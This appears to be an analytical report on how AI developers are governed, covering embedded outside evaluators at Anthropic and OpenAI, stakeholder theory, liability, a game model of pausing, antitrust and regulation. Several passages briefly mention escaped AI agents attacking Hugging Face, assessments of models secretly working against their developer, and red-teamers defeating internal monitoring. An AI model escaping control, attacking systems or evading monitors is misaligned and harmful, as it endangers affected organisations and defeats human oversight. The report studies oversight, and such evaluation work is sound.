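On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

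Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with one without revealing what it covers. Reuters describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Permission to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
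| Second | More information | No approval needed, and evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. Building trust gradually with a new partner is reasonable, but readers should treat a first-tier report differently, because they cannot tell what it would have contained if it had not needed Anthropic's approval. Anthropic has also announced work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture.

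Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the practice of stationing government inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. A bank does not choose or invite its inspectors, and they work for an authority that can order it to change. METR is at Anthropic by agreement and has no such authority behind it. METR does give the public more information, since bank inspectors keep most of their findings confidential.

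In an earlier project, redaction limited the evidence that outside evaluators could publish. From August to October, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but had no unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this removal, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

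Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger METR was warning about. He also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them.

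His argument is plausible, and a commercial motive for the redactions would not make it false. But it means the public has to take METR's word for conclusions, where it previously had to take Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR gains nothing from Anthropic's sales. The embedded team has stronger terms on paper, since Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information from the team's reports. But one of these categories, "model architecture", is broad, so the value of the terms will depend on how narrowly Anthropic interprets it.

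### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It described their work as a first phase and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The assessors get access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to what each assessment needs. The terms differ:

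| Assessor | Scope | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
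| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

Apollo has published the most detail. According to thezvi, it will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will issue two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These publication terms are better than those Anthropic gives its first-tier evaluators.

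Apollo's terms are much stricter about what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team ran a model for a weekend with its monitor switched off. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it delays or weakens a report when the most important facts are ones that people know but haven't written down.

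OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a manager will realize that the company would learn of the meeting. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, apparently for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. All three now say the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have a dispute with the company, but they know better than most how such a collaboration works.

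Other critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Mowshowitz says that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

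OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to meet employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

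The critics are right about the promise, because a person who works for four months, needs permission to talk to colleagues and cannot read the company's messages does not have an employee's access. Anthropic had agreed to broader terms with METR a month earlier, so the lack of standards does not explain the gap. Narrow access can still be useful. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research reported finding several previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of attempts to defeat it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect releases.

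### Whether evaluators give affected people a say

Embedded evaluators give the people at risk better information but no part in the developer's decisions. An evaluator cannot stop a release, and neither company's announced terms let a hospital association or a foreign government ask an evaluator to investigate something. The developer and the evaluator agree on the scope. If the Australian government wanted to know whether OpenAI's agents might enter its systems again, it would depend on one of the four assessors having agreed to investigate that question.

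Evaluators also depend on the companies more than auditors should. The developer picks them, decides what they can see and can decline to renew the agreement. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They were probably right to worry about losing access, since no law would have required developers to provide it.

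Limited time and staff also restrict how much use they can make of their access. OpenAI first planned that investigation as two days on site. It grew to six days over three visits, but the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

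Better information can still lead to influence if it reaches someone with power. Anthropic's trustees could use METR's findings when they decide whether to approve a Risk Report or replace a director. Employees could cite the findings in an internal dispute, and a legislator could use them to write a better rule. A public authority can also act on what it learns, and it doesn't need the company's consent. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what he said were dozens of similar incidents. The hospital association benefits from the information only if one of these people acts on its behalf.

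Hugging Face may be an exception. Escaped AI agents have attacked the company, and Anthropic has been in talks with it about bringing it in as an evaluator. Its engineers would know what such an attack looks like to the victim and might ask questions that safety researchers would not. But it would be evaluating Anthropic, while the agents that attacked it belonged to OpenAI, and it could not represent a hospital with no engineers to spare.

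A developer could give other affected parties a modest say by letting them question its evaluators and promising to publish a response to every finding. The evaluators could report their answers without revealing the secret evidence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered this.

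## Where stakeholder theory's assumptions come under strain

Most writers on stakeholder theory had ordinary companies in mind. A car maker that closes a factory knows roughly whom the closure will hurt, has dealt with most of them before and can pay them some compensation. It acts under existing labour laws, and if it keeps the factory open, the workers keep their jobs. An AI developer that releases a frontier model may not be able to count on any of this. How much that matters depends on which assumptions a particular version of the theory relies on.

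### Listing the stakeholders

Managers can weigh stakeholders' interests only if they know who the stakeholders are and there are not too many of them. Any version of the theory that advises managers relies on this assumption. Evan and Freeman's proposal relies on it most, because a board can seat representatives of only a handful of groups.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that managers may be unable to identify in advance who a decision will harm. Even if they could, people in the same group may want opposite things, such as patients who fear a cyberattack and patients waiting for a drug that the model could help discover.

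A defender of stakeholder theory can reply that managers never needed to know stakeholders by name. An engineer who designs a bridge doesn't know who will cross it, but she knows that heavy lorries will. A developer can likewise start from types of harm and ask who would suffer each one. This is a good answer if the aim is to protect people, but it is less helpful for letting them take part, because unknown victims cannot choose a representative and somebody else has to choose one for them.

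### Duties based on cooperation

Contractual definitions of stakeholders and Robert Phillips's fairness theory base a company's special duties on exchange or cooperation. A bystander has neither bought anything from the developer nor contributed to it. Phillips thought companies owe bystanders only the ordinary moral duties that everyone has, but his own principle may imply that they owe bystanders more.

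Phillips's principle ties what a company owes to the benefits it accepts. One of these is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Strine points out that people created limited liability, and concludes that society should decide how companies may use AI. A stakeholder theorist could also conclude that a company owes something to everyone it might harm. When it causes more damage than it can pay for, its victims bear the rest, so everyone at risk is in effect giving it free insurance.

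Under limited liability, a company's owners don't have to cover damage that the company can't pay for, so the people harmed bear the rest. A local bakery has this protection too, but it will almost never cause that much damage, so it owes its neighbours very little in return. An AI developer whose worst accident could cost several times its value is in effect getting a lot of free insurance from bystanders, and it owes them more as the danger grows. It could meet that obligation by giving them a say in its safety policy, but it could also do so by buying liability insurance.

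### Compensation after the harm

Friedman and Jensen wanted companies to pursue profit while the law dealt with harm to outsiders. If the law does this by making companies pay damages, victims must be able to prove their case and money must be able to make up for the harm. Both conditions could fail after an attack on a hospital. Patients may die, and the attacker may have used AI models from three companies, so that nobody can tell which one the attack depended on.

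Changes in the law could solve some of these problems. Strine would not let a company escape liability by saying it didn't understand its own AI. The company would have to show from experience that its system was safer and more reliable than human decision-making alone. He would consider relaxing his rule of liability without fault once sound methods exist for judging whether a company took enough care.

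Insurance could help too. Since 1957, the US Price-Anderson Act has covered liability for nuclear accidents. Each operator of a large reactor has to carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute. The scheme can raise more than $10 billion and gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. A similar scheme for AI developers would pay for most incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It would cover only a small fraction of a disaster costing trillions of dollars, and it could not compensate people who had died.

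### Balancing by interested managers

Some versions of stakeholder theory leave managers to balance competing interests, and assume that managers can do this fairly even though they gain when one side wins. The public benefit corporation relies on the same assumption about its directors, who do the balancing.

Anthropic has conceded part of the difficulty. According to Williams and Freund, it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 partly because the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold, which would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A conflict of interest can therefore affect whether managers recognise a danger as well as what they do about it. Under the new policy, fewer consequences follow automatically from such a finding, which makes it easier to report honestly but also means that it protects people less.

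Defenders can point out that conflicts of interest are common and that professions have ways to manage them. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case, and a patient can get a second opinion from a surgeon who won't be paid for the operation. A developer could let people who own none of its shares decide on thresholds. But managers without shares would still be under pressure from shareholders. Strine argues that large institutional investors, which face short-term pressures themselves, push managers to deliver returns now or be replaced. These remedies work best when someone other than the managers decides, and defenders who adopt them no longer rely on managers to balance interests fairly.

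### Rules set by the state

Friedman's and Jensen's arguments both depend on a government that makes adequate rules in time. Events in September 2026 show why it might not. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed, and that President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Saxena reported that in September the bill's sponsor thought Congress might combine it with other bills in time for a December vote.

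Competition between governments makes the problem worse. Strine argues that companies have played rich countries off against each other on tax and labour rights. He worries that small tax havens will attract AI companies by shielding their investors and managers from liability, although where a company is registered doesn't change how dangerous its system is.

A defender can answer that AI companies are already subject to many laws. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a federal task force studying how existing liability laws apply to them. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' controls on AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk*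 (2026) reports that the guidance emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what systems may do without human approval.

These laws give developers good reasons to be careful. But prosecutors and courts mostly act after something has gone wrong, and existing American law does not specify what chance of a pandemic is too high.

### One company's choice and the total risk

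Advice to weigh a decision's effects on stakeholders assumes that the decision makes a difference. If Anthropic holds back a model that could help criminals attack hospitals, and a competitor releases a similar model a month later, the hospitals are hardly any safer. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a company selling an oil field to another company, which moves the climate risk without reducing it. The comparison is fair, though four of the five authors worked at Google, which benefits from the idea that restraint by one company achieves little.

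Anthropic has based its safety policy on this problem since version 3.0. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
2. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the others set the pace. The one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
3. The world could then be less safe than if the careful developer had continued.
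4. Therefore a careful developer should not promise to pause regardless of what others do.

Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Its policy now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the automated-research threshold, for example, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed logs of its own AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and Risk Reports that outsiders review, but it does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

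### A game with two developers

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Two developers, Careful and Hasty, each decide whether to pause or go ahead with a new generation of models. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe in the next two years.

| | Hasty pauses | Hasty goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful pauses** | 1% | 6% |
| **Careful goes ahead** | 3% | 5% |

If Hasty goes ahead, a pause by Careful raises the risk from 5% to 6%. One fewer company is building dangerous models, but Hasty no longer has Careful's safety research to copy or its example to live up to. Anthropic's argument is correct in this case. But if Hasty pauses, Careful should pause too, because that cuts the risk from 3% to 1%.

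Careful may not know what Hasty will do. If *p* is the probability that Hasty pauses, then the expected risk is:

*Careful pauses: 1% × p + 6% × (1 − p) = 6% − 5% × p*

*Careful goes ahead: 3% × p + 5% × (1 − p) = 5% − 2% × p*

Pausing is safer if *p* is more than one third, so Careful doesn't need to be sure that Hasty will pause, or even think it likely.

Money changes the game. Suppose that each company is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would bankrupt it, so that every percentage point of risk costs it $10 billion on average. A company earns $90 billion if it goes ahead alone, $40 billion if both go ahead, $30 billion if both pause, and nothing if it pauses alone. Subtracting the expected losses gives these results, in billions of dollars:

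| | Hasty pauses | Hasty goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful pauses** | Careful +20, Hasty +20 | Careful −60, Hasty +30 |
| **Careful goes ahead** | Careful +60, Hasty −30 | Careful −10, Hasty −10 |

Each company does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. But when both go ahead, each loses $10 billion, whereas each would have gained $20 billion if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

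The two tables together show why outsiders find it hard to judge a developer's motives. If Hasty goes ahead, both safety and money favour Careful going ahead too. The two motives lead to different choices only if Hasty pauses, when safety favours pausing and money favours going ahead. Anthropic's promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards, are valuable because they apply in such situations.

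### When the argument excuses too much

The argument is sound if the competitor would go ahead anyway and is close enough behind to take the lead, and if the careful company's frontier work prevents more danger than its own models add. The last condition is the hardest to check. If Hasty slowed down once nobody was chasing it, the 6% in the table might be 4%, and pausing would be safer whatever Hasty did. Nobody has measured this effect, and the company that wants to go ahead is the one estimating it.

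Another problem is that any developer can use the argument. Hasty's executives may sincerely believe they run the careful company. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. If each company in the game thinks it is Careful, both go ahead, and the public faces a 5% risk when it could have faced 1%.

The same difficulty affects the claim that a model adds little to existing danger. Suppose ten developers each add half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. Each can say that its own share is small, but together they add five percentage points. Even one developer's share is $25 billion of expected harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit warned in 1984 against judging an act only by its own effects when it belongs to a set of acts that together cause serious harm.

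The argument also applies much better to a long pause than to other safeguards. A company will rarely lose its lead by testing for an extra week. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals.

Finally, a pause may change what competitors do. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They also fear that some of the many companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may now cite its change as an excuse to weaken their own.

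Anthropic's conditions for delaying are stricter than the game would justify. Its promise to match competitors' safeguards requires "strong evidence" about all of them, whereas in the example a probability of just over one third was enough to justify a pause. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them, while the new policy begins with weaker commitments and adds to them if competitors do well or Anthropic has a clear lead. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, the weaker commitments now stay in place.

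The policy does make the excuse easier to examine. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with others, it must explain in its Risk Report what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In March 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less on regulation than its own argument required. That criticism is weaker now that Anthropic has drafted a bill and its chief executive has called for the industry to slow down.

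A person harmed by Careful's model may have a complaint even if going ahead lowers the total risk. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought it was too simple to conclude that George should accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Similarly, Careful can say that going ahead made the world safer on average, but it still owes its victims an answer for its own part in the harm.

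### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

In the game, Careful, Hasty and the public would all gain if the two companies agreed to pause together. A stakeholder theorist could recommend this, since Freeman defined stakeholders broadly enough to include competitors and advised managers to look for solutions that serve several groups. But in the United States the agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and two competitors who agree to release fewer products look much like a cartel. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protection for joint research covers such a slowdown only partly.

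Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one unnamed antitrust expert cited this case as a reason not to weigh safety benefits against lost competition. Most of the experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a special exemption for AI companies, but many wanted official guidance.

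Some kinds of cooperation between AI developers carry much less legal risk than others. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing information about attacks, flaws and incidents to sharing cybersecurity information, which the government said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Discussing release dates, spending on training or the pace of development is riskier, because companies compete on them. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

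Companies have little official guidance on how far they can collaborate on safety without breaking antitrust law. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that officials were still working on new ones. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Dario Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety, and that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies feared it would strengthen the largest developers. OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, which had been going on for several weeks by mid-September. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about cyber and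 biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data, according to NDTV Profit. As described, the bill would not protect an agreement to pause AI development.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI products filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint relies on the executives' public statements supporting the essay. The subscribers will probably need more evidence, because the executives could have supported the essay without agreeing on a plan.

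Whatever its outcome, the case shows which outsiders the law allows to object. Paying users can sue if they think developers agreed to slow down, but hospital patients have no equivalent antitrust claim if developers race each other and make an attack more likely.

Developers can avoid most of the problem by asking the government to slow everyone down, though this works only if the government acts. American law generally protects joint appeals to government, and the subscribers do not object to the companies seeking regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

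### Political corporate responsibility

Some scholars have concluded that companies with this much power need a different theory. The business ethicists Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo argued in 2007 that global companies had taken on tasks that used to belong to governments, such as setting labour standards in countries where the state did not. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Some companies make decisions of a kind that governments normally make.
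2. Political power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can demand reasons and contest them in public.
3. Elections do not provide this when companies operate across borders or where governments are weak.
4. Therefore these companies must justify their decisions in public deliberation with the people they affect.

They drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that decisions gain legitimacy from open discussion in which the better argument can win. One of their examples was the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for sustainable timber. Its members are divided into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes.

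The theory fits a developer that chooses how much catastrophic risk to accept, because a private company is then making a public decision. It also covers foreigners and people who have never dealt with the company. For example, a hospital association could expect to see a draft risk threshold, argue against it and receive a public answer.

Friedman would have objected that deliberation doesn't make executives elected officials, and may make people comfortable with power that executives should not have. Scherer and Palazzo could reply that the company is already making the decision, so the practical question is whether it has to justify that decision. A more serious weakness is that the company usually organises the discussion. It can choose the question, outspend everyone else and stop when it dislikes the answers. The timber council partly avoids this by giving other members votes, but no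 AI developer has accepted a similar arrangement for its safety policy.

### Human rights due diligence

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under the Principles, governments have a duty to protect human rights, and companies have a separate responsibility to respect them even if governments fail. Companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which has four main steps:

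1. They identify how their activities might harm people's rights, and consult the people who might be affected.
2. They act on what they find.
3. They check whether their actions worked.
4. They report publicly on what they did.

A company that causes or contributes to harm should also help put it right. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes similar steps in its guidelines for multinational companies.

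This approach handles several of these problems better than stakeholder theory does. People have rights whether or not they have dealt with the company, so a patient in Australia counts as much as a subscriber. Managers don't need a complete list of victims, because they can start with the most severe harms. As Allison-Hope and colleagues explain, severity depends on how many people a harm affects, how grave it is, and whether anyone can put it right. A pandemic would rank near the top on all three. Under the Principles, a company that lacks the influence to prevent a harm should also try to gain more, for example by working with others, so a developer could not justify inaction simply by pointing to its competitors.

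Companies should consult the people they affect, but those people cannot veto a company's decisions. If a company cannot consult them directly, it should turn to credible independent experts or civil society groups. The OECD guidelines also require each government that has signed up to them to maintain a national contact point, an office that hears complaints about companies and can offer mediation. Campaign groups and trade unions can complain on behalf of others, but the office cannot order a company to do anything.

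Due diligence works best when a company can identify the people it might harm, such as villagers beside a mine. It sets no maximum acceptable chance of a catastrophe, so a developer could complete every step and still accept a risk that most people would reject. Some countries require due diligence. Under a 2017 French law, anyone with a sufficient legal interest can ask a court to order a company to carry it out. The law applies only to very large companies based in France, so it does not cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's parent company.

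### Regulation and liability

Supporters of plain regulation think both approaches give companies too much authority. Friedman argued that executives who weigh society's interests are doing a job that belongs to elected governments. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public, and wanted rules that apply before harm occurs. Strine also considers outside regulation central and wants the EU, the United States and other wealthy countries to cooperate on it, although he thinks companies' internal governance matters too.

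The table compares what the three approaches would offer a hospital association that fears a new model.

| | Political corporate responsibility | Human rights due diligence | Regulation and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a foreign association included? | Yes | Yes | Often only as a commenter or a claimant after harm |
| Does it have a say before release? | Yes, in public discussion | Yes, through consultation | Yes, when officials invite comments on a rule |
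| Who owes it an answer? | The company | The company, through public reporting | The agency, if the law requires reasons |
| Can it challenge the decision? | Only by public pressure | Through a contact point, or a court where the law allows | Through a regulator or court, if the law gives it that right |
| Can the company withdraw the arrangement? | Yes | Yes, unless a law requires it | No |

Regulation has a further advantage in the two-developer game because it can change the payoffs for both developers. If Careful alone adopts public deliberation or due diligence, Hasty can still go ahead. With a legal penalty of $60 billion for going ahead without adequate safeguards, each developer would do better by pausing, whatever the other did, and the risk would fall from 5% to 1%.

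That result depends on the law applying to both companies. If Hasty were in a country without the penalty, the law would stop only Careful, and the risk would rise from 5% to 6%. Anthropic recommends for a similar reason that countries align their rules, including the evidence they require from developers. Until they do, a government considering a strict national law, like Careful, has to guess whether its restraint will lead others to follow or let them get ahead.
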